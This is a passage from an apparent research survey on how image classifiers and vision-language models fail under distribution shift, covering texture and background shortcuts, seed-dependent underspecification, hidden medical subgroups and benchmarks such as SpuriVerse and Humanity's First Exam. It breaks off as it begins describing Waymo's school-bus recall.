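A network's design also affects which shortcut it takes. A convolutional network detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so it could not have relied on position in this way. A larger training set doesn't necessarily help, because most new photographs of cows will also show them on grass. The data also can't determine which rule is right. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that a model should use shape to recognise birds in unusual places, but that colour or texture may be a better guide to traffic signs.

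### Shape against texture

Researchers already knew that image classifiers did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, which suggested that they relied on texture. But such pictures look unlike anything in the training data, so the networks might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, avoided this problem by using pictures whose shape and texture indicated different categories. A program repainted a photograph of one object with the texture of another, producing for example a cat with elephant skin. The team made 1,280 such pictures in 16 everyday categories, using only originals that four ImageNet networks had all classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category.

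The result is a shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Who classified the pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. There were many of these because a substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. The 22.1% therefore measures preference between the two cues, not accuracy.

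The team then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Since the network's design was the same, the original preference for texture must have come largely from the training data. Another test shows how far a network can rely on texture in ImageNet. A network that can see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, included the right class among its five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, it did so for 10%.

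Training on the repainted pictures alone made networks prefer shape, but it lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on a mixture of repainted and ordinary pictures, and then on more ordinary ones, brought accuracy back to 76.7%. Training with painted textures barely raised accuracy on ImageNet-A. Either texture was not the main reason for the failures on ImageNet-A, or the training changed how networks classify repainted pictures without changing much else.

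Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which the parts of a natural scene together form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the pictures. One trained on repainted pictures named it in only 14.3%, although it was among the most shape-biased networks on the cue-conflict test.

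Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also had trouble with this test. Llama 4 Scout found 12.5% of the hidden shapes, GPT-4o 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, despite being prompted to look for a shape. Lu and colleagues put the usual shape bias of neural networks at 0.2 to 0.4, still far below the human 0.96 after several years of growth in models and data.

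Their own remedy imitates a child's developing eyesight by starting training with blurred, faint, nearly colourless pictures that gradually become sharper. In a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures, the strongest version raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70, with an accuracy of 65.0% compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. The strongest version, when trained on ImageNet, found 36.2% of the hidden shapes, which was more than any other model tested but still not many.

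### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers depend on an object's background. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and used a program to cut out the objects and paste them onto other backgrounds. A dog, for example, was pasted onto the background of another dog picture in one version and onto a background from a random class in the other.

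A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with backgrounds from a random class. The first drop, of 14 points, occurs even though the new background suits the object, probably in large part because cutting and pasting leaves visible traces. Xiao and colleagues therefore count only the further drop of 6 points as the effect of the background's class. This second drop was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for five trained on the nine classes alone. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the number of pictures or the fineness of the classes explained the difference, but found no evidence that either did.

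Networks can also learn from the background alone. They classified 40% to 50% of pictures correctly after training on pictures with the object removed, compared with 11% for guessing.

For 87.5% of objects, the study found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. One insect background had this effect on 52% of the non-insect objects. Like ImageNet-A, these figures come from a deliberate search for failures. A randomly chosen background causes far fewer errors, and the gap of 6 to 14 points is a better measure of its effect.

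A model can be right to use the background, since context helps people too. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on randomly mixed backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 points but fell on the originals. More accurate networks tended to get more information from backgrounds and also to lose less accuracy when the background changed, so a model can use the background and still recognize the object when the background is misleading.

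*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as semantic distance increases, which is roughly how unusual the new setting is for the object. The experiment also places the cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random-noise backgrounds, which helps separate the effect of a misleading scene from the effect of having no scene.

### Same test score, different random seed

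In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained in the same way often have different faults, which means the training data alone doesn't determine which shortcut a network learns. They trained the same network many times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other chance events in training.

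They introduce the idea with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but neither number separately. Suppose that infections grow by 0.2 a day. That fits β = 0.3 and D = 10, and it fits β = 0.7 and D = 2 equally well. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β × D. The first pair gives R = 3 and a peak of 30%, while the second gives R = 1.4 and a peak below 5%. Whatever the fitting program happened to start from determines which forecast comes out.

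For the image experiment, the team trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet and 30 versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million pictures. The BiT versions differed only in the last stage of training. The team then ran all the networks on two stress tests, which check behaviour that the standard test doesn't cover: ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles, and ImageNet pictures with severe artificial corruptions. The number in brackets is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between copies.

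| Test | 50 ResNet-50s | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the standard test. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best and worst of the 50 models differ by about 11 points on pixelated pictures and by half a point on ordinary ones. A model's standard score didn't reliably predict how well it would do on corrupted pictures, and its score on one corruption didn't reliably predict its score on another.

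The table also shows that underspecification sometimes explains little of a model's drop in accuracy. All 50 ResNet-50s scored close to 26% on ObjectNet, and changing the seed moved that score by only a few tenths of a point, so the copies share nearly all of the drop. Underspecification accounts for the small differences between them, but the low average must have another cause, such as a shortcut that they all learned or the difficulty of the pictures. A developer can't fix the low average by retraining with a different seed.

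The medical results support the same conclusion but rest on fewer models. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values of the final training stage. The team measured each copy's AUC, the chance that it scores a random diseased eye higher than a random healthy one. AUC varied more between copies on 287 photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the 3,712 photographs of the standard test, and the smaller sample would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the fifth, so a clinic using that camera would have got different probabilities depending on which copy the developer shipped.

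D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, and compared their accuracy on different skin types. They tested whether the differences between copies could be due to chance for four of the skin types, and for one of these the copies differed more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, because four tests would produce at least one result this strong about 11% of the time by chance. The team calls the analysis exploratory.

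Simple models had the problem too. The team built 1,000 linear formulas that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genes. Many genetic variants occur together in clusters, and the formulas differed in which variant they used to represent each cluster. All did about equally well on British participants, but their ranking on that group barely predicted their ranking on non-British participants (a correlation of 0.135).

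The random seed can even affect a model's use of a particular shortcut. When 100 versions of the language model BERT judged how similar two sentences were, their test scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but some versions linked occupations to gender much more strongly than others. The correlation between these links and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Among all the models that a given design can produce, Teney and colleagues consider the largest set whose members all have low error on the training and validation data but nearly always disagree with one another on shifted inputs. They define the degree of underspecification as the size of this set as a fraction of all the models. They conclude that validation data from the training source cannot identify the model that will perform best under a shift, unless the developer adds some assumption about the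 shift.

This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found between standard and shifted accuracy. They compared models whose standard accuracy differs widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose standard accuracy is the same. The choice among equally accurate models hardly matters where the points lie close to the line, as on ImageNetV2, but it matters a great deal on the tumour slides from a new hospital, where such models got very different scores.

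### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Medical labels are often coarser than the conditions they describe. "Fracture", for example, may cover both a clean break and a hairline crack that is easy to miss. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) calls such unrecognised subgroups "hidden stratification". These subgroups can affect a model's performance and the patients who depend on it.

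They measured the effect in three ways: by labelling the test images with a fuller list of subgroups, by looking for patterns in the model's errors, and by letting an algorithm group similar images. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. An overall score can easily hide such a difference when the subgroup is small, as with the dark photographs in the earlier worked example.

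One task in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is to tell from microscope pictures whether an ovarian follicle is at its earliest stage or has started growing. The correct criterion is the arrangement of cell layers, but a network can also do fairly well by using size, because 83% of the early follicles in the collection are small and 80% of the growing ones are large. An ordinary network got 84.5% of the test pictures right, but in the worst of the four groups defined by stage and size, its accuracy was 48.1%, no better than chance. The whole test set had only about 150 pictures, so the second figure is rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

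The researchers could make the split because they knew that size mattered. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the information hospitals record most easily doesn't always match the subgroups on which models fail, and that most methods for protecting subgroups assume somebody has already labelled those subgroups.

### Training remedies and the trouble with checking them

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a small subgroup has little influence. Group DRO, the standard alternative, minimises the error of the worst group:

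ordinary training: minimise the average loss over all examples

Group DRO: minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a remedy that takes less compute, retrains only the network's last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. It assumes that the network has already learned useful features but gives too much weight to the wrong ones.

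Both have worked well when there were hundreds of examples of the rare groups. Delzer and Bender tested them in a harsher setting that they consider more realistic for medicine. Except for the follicle dataset, their datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and in the most extreme versions a misleading cue matched the label 98% of the time. Each rare group then had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. In one dataset the task was to find tumours in tissue slides, and the cue was the slide's colour, which depended on the hospital. An uncorrected network scored 99.0% on the validation pictures, which had the same misleading cue. On a test set with equal groups it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the worst group.

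The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups, after correction with the true group labels where a method needs them. The middle column is a simple average of the results for nine datasets.

| Method | Nine datasets | Tumour slides, 98% cue |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 78.7% |

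The last method edits each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the object has really changed class. If only the cue has changed, the edited picture is added to the training set with its old label. The method's lead is impressive but partly reflects better information, because the teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data. Bender also helped to develop the method. DFR and Group DRO were at a disadvantage because DFR normally uses fresh data and Group DRO normally trains a network from the start. Here both had to repair networks that, in most cases, had already memorised the rare training pictures, so the error on those pictures was close to zero and there was little left for either method to reduce.

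Checking the repairs was harder still. The researchers chose the settings for most methods by accuracy on the validation groups, which was consistently higher than accuracy on the test set. With two pictures in a rare group, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time will get both pictures right one time in four. If a developer tries 20 settings that each produce such a model, and their results are independent, at least one will almost certainly score 100%. For a network that had to recognise blond hair, one version of a correction method scored higher on the validation pictures than another version the researchers had tried, but did worse on the test set.

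The problem is worse without group labels. The study also tested finding the groups automatically, but this produced no usable groups for the hair dataset, where the misleading cue was the person's gender. So the remedies work best when a developer already knows the cue and has plenty of exceptions to it. In that case, collecting more exceptions might have solved the problem anyway.

### Misleading cues in vision-language models

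In most of these experiments, researchers chose the cues in advance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead started from a model's mistakes. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers kept 194 of these. For example, an open umbrella can lead a model to say that it is raining when the sun is plainly shining.

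To test each explanation, the team generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue. Some of these cases probably passed by chance. With ten pictures of each kind, a model that is right 70% of the time on both will show such a gap about one time in nine, and each case was tested on three models. Chance could therefore explain roughly 30% of cases passing, but 64% passed, so many of the cues must have had a real effect.

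Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, among them the leading ones of early 2025:

| Model | Original pictures with a misleading cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

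All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original pictures. GPT-4o's score means little, because the pictures were selected using its errors, but the other scores show that the mistakes transfer between models from different companies. Scoring below chance also suggests that the models tended to choose a particular wrong answer. The comparison with ordinary questions is harder to interpret, because those questions were a random sample and may have been easier for other reasons.

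Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features and describe them first raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its score on ordinary questions fell by about 2 points. Further training produced a larger gain in a small Qwen model. After it was trained on generated pictures for some of the cues, its score on original pictures with cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

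Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene. It may also have learned simply to avoid whatever answer seemed obvious, since the tempting answer was wrong in every training example. That habit would hurt it on ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced both the damage, to 74.5%, and the gain, to 64.8%.

### How often a cue misleads

In these experiments, the researchers chose how often a cue would mislead. Every cue-conflict picture has the wrong texture and every SpuriVerse picture contains a misleading cue, so the results measure how strongly a model responds to such cues, not how many errors they cause in ordinary use.

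Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, treat these as separate quantities. For a single cue, their formula is:

predicted error = error on ordinary questions + (reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads)

To measure reliance on the scene, they digitally erase an object, such as a television remote, from a photograph but leave the things that usually appear with it. They then ask the model whether the object is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited photograph. The difference between the two error rates is the measure of reliance, so errors caused by the editing mostly cancel out.

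The measurements also predicted errors on unedited photographs. Across 18 open models, reliance on the scene had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often a model reported absent objects that the scene suggested. In a similar test with text, the researchers pasted a misleading word onto pictures. The resulting scores predicted which models would be fooled by real handwritten stickers, with a correlation of 0.93 for nine models that were not used to design the method. But the models that relied most on scenes were not generally the ones that relied most on text, so a single ranking would not accurately describe resistance to both kinds of misleading cue.

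The added error depends heavily on the share of questions that are misleading. That share was about 2% in test sets that asked about random objects, and 7% in a set of questions that people had written about photographs. With a reliance of 0.3, a cue that misleads on 2% of questions adds 0.6 points to the error rate, which few developers would notice, but a cue that misleads on 80% adds 24 points. A building inspector who uses a model to check for missing safety equipment may be closer to the 80% case, because the whole scene suggests that the equipment should be there.

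Mohammad and Younis used the formula to choose among 21 models for new test sets in which most questions were misleading, and they fixed their predictions in advance. On two collections of photographs, the models they chose this way had an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model that did best on ordinary questions. On a third, the formula brought no clear gain because nearly all the models answered the misleading questions correctly. The shares of 2% and 7% come from research collections, so the inspector would still have to estimate the share from pictures of real buildings.

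## Tests of current language and vision-language models on easy inputs

The best models of 2026 still fail, though rarely, on some questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test from a team at Google, put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if they answered four versions of it correctly, four times each.

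One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

### Choosing questions that fool a model

Kelly and colleagues started from model mistakes that people had shared on social media, and wrote new questions that test the same basic skills. They kept a question only if it was simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a wrong answer look absurd. They also asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each candidate question four times, and dropped the question if all 20 answers were right.

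This filter is much weaker than the one used to build ImageNet-A. If every model got a question right 95% of the time, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 runs would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. So the filter mostly removes questions that models almost never get wrong.

For each of these questions, or seeds, the team wrote four variants that changed names, wording or layout but kept the skill and the difficulty the same. Each variant had to fool at least one of seven models. This gave 315 families of five questions, which the team then cut down:

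- Four people answered each seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. If two or more of them got it wrong, the whole family went. That removed 64 families.
- An audit removed 115 of the remaining 251, because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.
- The team dropped one variant from each of the last 136 families, which left 544 questions.

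The audit rejected nearly half of the families that reached it. Selecting questions that models get wrong seems to collect flawed questions as well as hard ones, just as selecting photographs that models misclassify also collects mislabelled ones.

On the remaining seeds, a single person answers correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The questions are easy in that most people can answer them, but people still make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistently one person would answer all the questions in a family.

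### How the consistency score works

Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct is

score for one question = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The score drops very quickly:

| Correct answers out of six | Score |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5/15, or 0.33 |
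| 4 | 1/15, or 0.07 |
| 3 or fewer | 0 |

A family's score is the product of its four question scores, which is the chance that 16 answers, four drawn at random from each question's six, are all correct. One wrong answer among the family's 24 cuts its score from 1 to a third. A model's overall score is the average over all 136 families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest, at 18.6%.

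Kelly and colleagues compare this with the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is correct, which is above 98% for every model, and conclude that models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. But a model can score 100% on that measure by reliably answering just one of the four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, but when each question is measured separately, the chance that at least one of its four answers is right is only 97.9%. It must therefore miss about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time.

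### Errors cluster on questions more than in families

Any model that makes mistakes will score lower when it has to be right 16 times in a row, so a fall from 98% to 92% is not by itself evidence of erratic behaviour. The table shows how much lower under two assumptions. The third column is single-try accuracy raised to the power of 16, which assumes that every answer is independent. The fourth is calculated from a model's actual consistency on single questions and assumes only that the four questions in a family are independent of one another.

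| Model | Single-try accuracy | If all 16 answers were independent | If only the four questions were independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 18.6% |

The actual scores are far above the third column, so models repeat their errors on the same questions much more often than they would if the errors fell at random. For the top 12 models, the scores are only 1.9 to 7.8 points above the fourth column, so missing one question is little help in predicting whether a model will miss the other three. Even this small excess may partly reflect the mix of tasks, since a model that is weak on pictures will do worse on every family that has them.

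Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error have an error on just one question. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture will usually count correctly in three similar ones. The missed question therefore looks more like a natural adversarial example, where something about that particular input causes the mistake, than evidence of a missing skill.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions together had 11 out of 324. Across families where at least three models fail, the question with the most errors accounts for 61% of the errors on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's errors fell on a random question in the family.

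Such questions call for caution for two reasons. First, the human volunteers answered only the seeds, so nobody has confirmed that the variant that fooled 15 models is easy for people, although it passed the audit. Second, some reference answers may be wrong. An AI judge thought that 3% of the wrong answers might be defensible, but that figure is an average over all 18 models, and the two weakest produced a third of the 5,552 wrong answers. The share could be higher for a model that makes few errors, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave only about 73 wrong answers. Two or three bad reference answers among the dozen or so questions it keeps missing would noticeably affect its score.

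### Mostly mistakes about pictures

Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers, while 58% of the questions include a picture. The most common kinds are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many answers are nearly correct, such as a count that is off by one or a list with one wrong item. The models repeatedly have trouble with partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

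Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned these categories. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, classified 72% of the errors as visual and chose the same cause as Claude in 84% of cases. The shares count every wrong answer equally, so they reflect the weaker models' errors more than those of the best models.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given. For instance, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle although a key condition was different. This is a shortcut in text, similar to the misleading cues in pictures that SpuriVerse collects.

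Different tasks are hard for people and for models. On the original 315 seeds, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on vision (84%). The models averaged 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83% on vision, though on the smaller final set of seeds. People were least accurate of all on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

Longer reasoning helps models much less with pictures than with text. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This may be because a model can correct a calculation error by reasoning further, but can't recover a detail it missed in the picture.

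Most of the pictures came from one of Google's image generators, so many of the questions, though easy, are not natural adversarial examples in the strict sense. The generator doesn't seem to have helped Google's models, since other models did best on the questions with pictures.

### Stopping models from guessing blind

A model can answer some questions about a picture without looking at it. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) measured this in *VLM-RobustBench* by giving models the questions from two existing tests without the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten possible answers, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without them. Random guessing would score 10%. On MMBench, which depends more on perception, it scored 88.4% with the pictures and 40.2% without them.

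*NaturalBench*, which Li, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to stop models from scoring well without using the images. It asks the same two questions about two photographs, and the correct answer to each question differs between the photographs. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to a question both times, so it gets exactly half of the answers right but never answers a question correctly for both photographs. A model that guesses at random between two options answers a given question correctly for both photographs one time in four, and gets all four answers right one time in 16.

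NaturalBench is another test set built from a model's failures, but with real photographs. It uses pairs of similar photographs that CLIP matched to the wrong captions. ChatGPT wrote questions whose answers differ between the two photographs, and people checked the results. Each pair has two questions, and when all four answers had to be right, people scored above 90%. Of the 53 models tested, even GPT-4o scored about 50 points lower. GPT-4o is now two years out of date, so this result doesn't show how current models perform, but the design is still useful because a model has to use the pictures to score well.

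### Small changes to a picture

In their main experiment, Saxena and colleagues altered the pictures instead of removing them. They used 49 kinds of alteration, such as blur, fog, compression and rotation. They applied 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, at one, which makes 133 settings. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, all much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

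How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, strongly reducing the brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if seen through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. The largest drop, up to 34 points, came from heavy resampling (recomputing the pixels at a different resolution).

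Saxena and colleagues also express each drop as a share of what the picture was worth to the model in the first place:

relative error = (accuracy on original pictures − accuracy on altered pictures) / (accuracy on original pictures − accuracy without pictures)

On MMBench, heavy resampling made the models lose 66% of the benefit of seeing the picture. A loss of 100% would mean they did no better than with no picture.

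Some of the other drops are harder to interpret. Inverting the colours lowered the score by 10.1 points and mirroring the image lowered it by 6.9, but the questions and accepted answers stayed the same. If a question asks what colour a car is, or what is on the left, the alteration changes the true answer, and a model that correctly reports what it sees loses the point. Blur and resampling don't have this problem, so the drops they cause are better evidence of a weakness.

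### Distribution shift without known training data

For most leading models, nobody outside the companies that built them knows what data they were trained on. This makes it difficult to say what would count as a distribution shift, because outsiders can't compare the test data with the training data.

The results in *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) are easy to misread for this reason. Han and colleagues built VisRO, a program that generates 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including mazes, metro maps and piles of cubes, and computes the correct answers from the scenes it draws. It produces a standard test split and another that they call "out-of-distribution". They tested each leading model on 60 puzzles of each kind from each split. The last row of the table is for a small model that they trained on VisRO puzzles and tested on ten times as many puzzles as each leading model.

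| Model | Standard split | "Out-of-distribution" split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on VisRO | 57.6% | 17.9% | 39.7 points |

"Out-of-distribution" here means outside the distribution of VisRO's training puzzles. The name is accurate for the small Qwen model, which was trained on those puzzles, but Han and colleagues did not train GPT-6 Astra on them. Both splits may be new to that model, or OpenAI may have trained it on puzzles like those in either one.

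The second split is also harder. In the cube-counting task, the answer is always at least 45, compared with at least 30 at the hardest standard level. People would find that harder too, and a wrong count of 45 half-hidden cubes isn't really a natural adversarial example. The 12-point drop therefore reflects the extra difficulty as well as any unfamiliarity, and we can't separate the two effects.

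On individual tasks, the label is a poor guide to how any one model will score. For the puzzle Flow Free, the second split uses a different program to lay out the paths and different materials to draw them, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 95% to 100%. On a pattern-completion task, it fell from 96.7% to 20.0%, while Gemini 4 Argon stayed at 98.3%. That task accounts for 3.2 points of GPT-6 Astra's 12-point drop. On the six tasks that Han and colleagues used for their main experiments, Gemini 4 Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on both splits.

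Researchers who don't have a model's training data can describe a shift only by saying how one set of test questions differs from another. They can at least make sure that the exact questions are new. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and keep 432 of the 544 private, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting. But a model may still have trained on many similar questions. VLM-RobustBench compares each picture with an altered copy, which shows how much the alteration matters but not whether the model has seen such alterations before.

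When a leading model fails, an outsider usually can't tell whether the input was unfamiliar or just hard. Success is equally ambiguous, because the model may have generalised well or seen something very similar in training.

### How answer format and labels change the score

A measured failure can also come from the way a test collects and marks answers. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o and four open models on 31,250 ImageNet photographs with new labels. They tried several ways of getting an answer:

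- In the closed format, the model picks from a list of all 1,000 classes, and any answer that isn't on the list counts as wrong.
- A more lenient version replaces an answer that isn't on the list with the class whose name is closest in meaning.
- In the open format, the model names the object freely, and a program finds the closest class.

With the same photographs and the original labels, LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% in the closed format, 52.7% in the lenient version and 62.0% in the open format. GPT-4o scored lowest in the open format, at 70.9% compared with 75.4% and 76.4% in the other two, so no single format is fair to every model. Multiple-choice scores also depend on which wrong options are offered. Replacing random options with classes that a good classifier tends to confuse lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%.

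Correcting the labels raised GPT-4o's best score from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at 90%, so the gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. The new scoring is also more lenient, because it accepts any labelled object in the picture and counts every answer as correct for the 4.3% of photographs that show nothing from the list. Those rules help EVA-02 too, but its overall score didn't rise, probably because it had learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. On photographs of a single object where the new label contradicts the old one, GPT-4o scored 38% and EVA-02 scored 27%.

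Almost half of GPT-4o's apparent disadvantage as a classifier was therefore due to the labels and the way its answers were scored. The newest models may have fewer problems with answer formats, but the labels and scoring are still worth checking before counting their wrong answers as failures of visual recognition.

### Rarer failures or a stable floor

Newer models make fewer mistakes on easy questions. On the vision tasks in Humanity's First Exam, the family score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which tests for weaknesses in models that handle both text and pictures, covers slightly older models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on its three groups of tasks rose from 42% to 56%, from 71% to 85% and from 65% to 84%, although GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on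 the first group.

Kelly and colleagues emphasise a more worrying interpretation, that ordinary scores measure what a model can do at its best and hide persistent basic errors. Their data support this for individual models. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are on questions it gets wrong every time, so asking again would rarely help. Its single-try score would be the same if the errors were scattered at random, but a majority vote over several answers would then remove most of them.

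The evidence that the floor stays the same from one model to the next is much weaker. Some of the progress could come from selection, since a new model tends to do better on questions chosen to fool an older one even if both fail equally often on easy questions in general. But the questions weren't chosen to fool any of the four models in the vision comparison, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the gains of 16 and 32 points. The team did use answers from some of the tested models in the later audit and in deciding which variants to drop, which may also have affected the scores. I expect later models to solve most of what is left in this test, as happened with ImageNet-A.

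These results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The questions are not a sample of what people ask, and the filter removed the ones that models always got right, so the best models' error rate on everyday easy questions could be well below 2%. A better way to follow the trend would be to repeat the search with each new generation of models and record how many easy questions the writers had to try for each one that a model got wrong. The failures would be getting rarer if that number kept rising, but if it stayed flat, they would only have moved to questions that the old tests don't contain.

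## Failures observed in deployed systems

Records of deployed systems give a better idea than research tests of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the inputs come from passengers, patients and customers. But the records contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and they often don't show whether a learned model caused the failure.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in 15 US cities. It expands by testing first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

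American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) has four steps:

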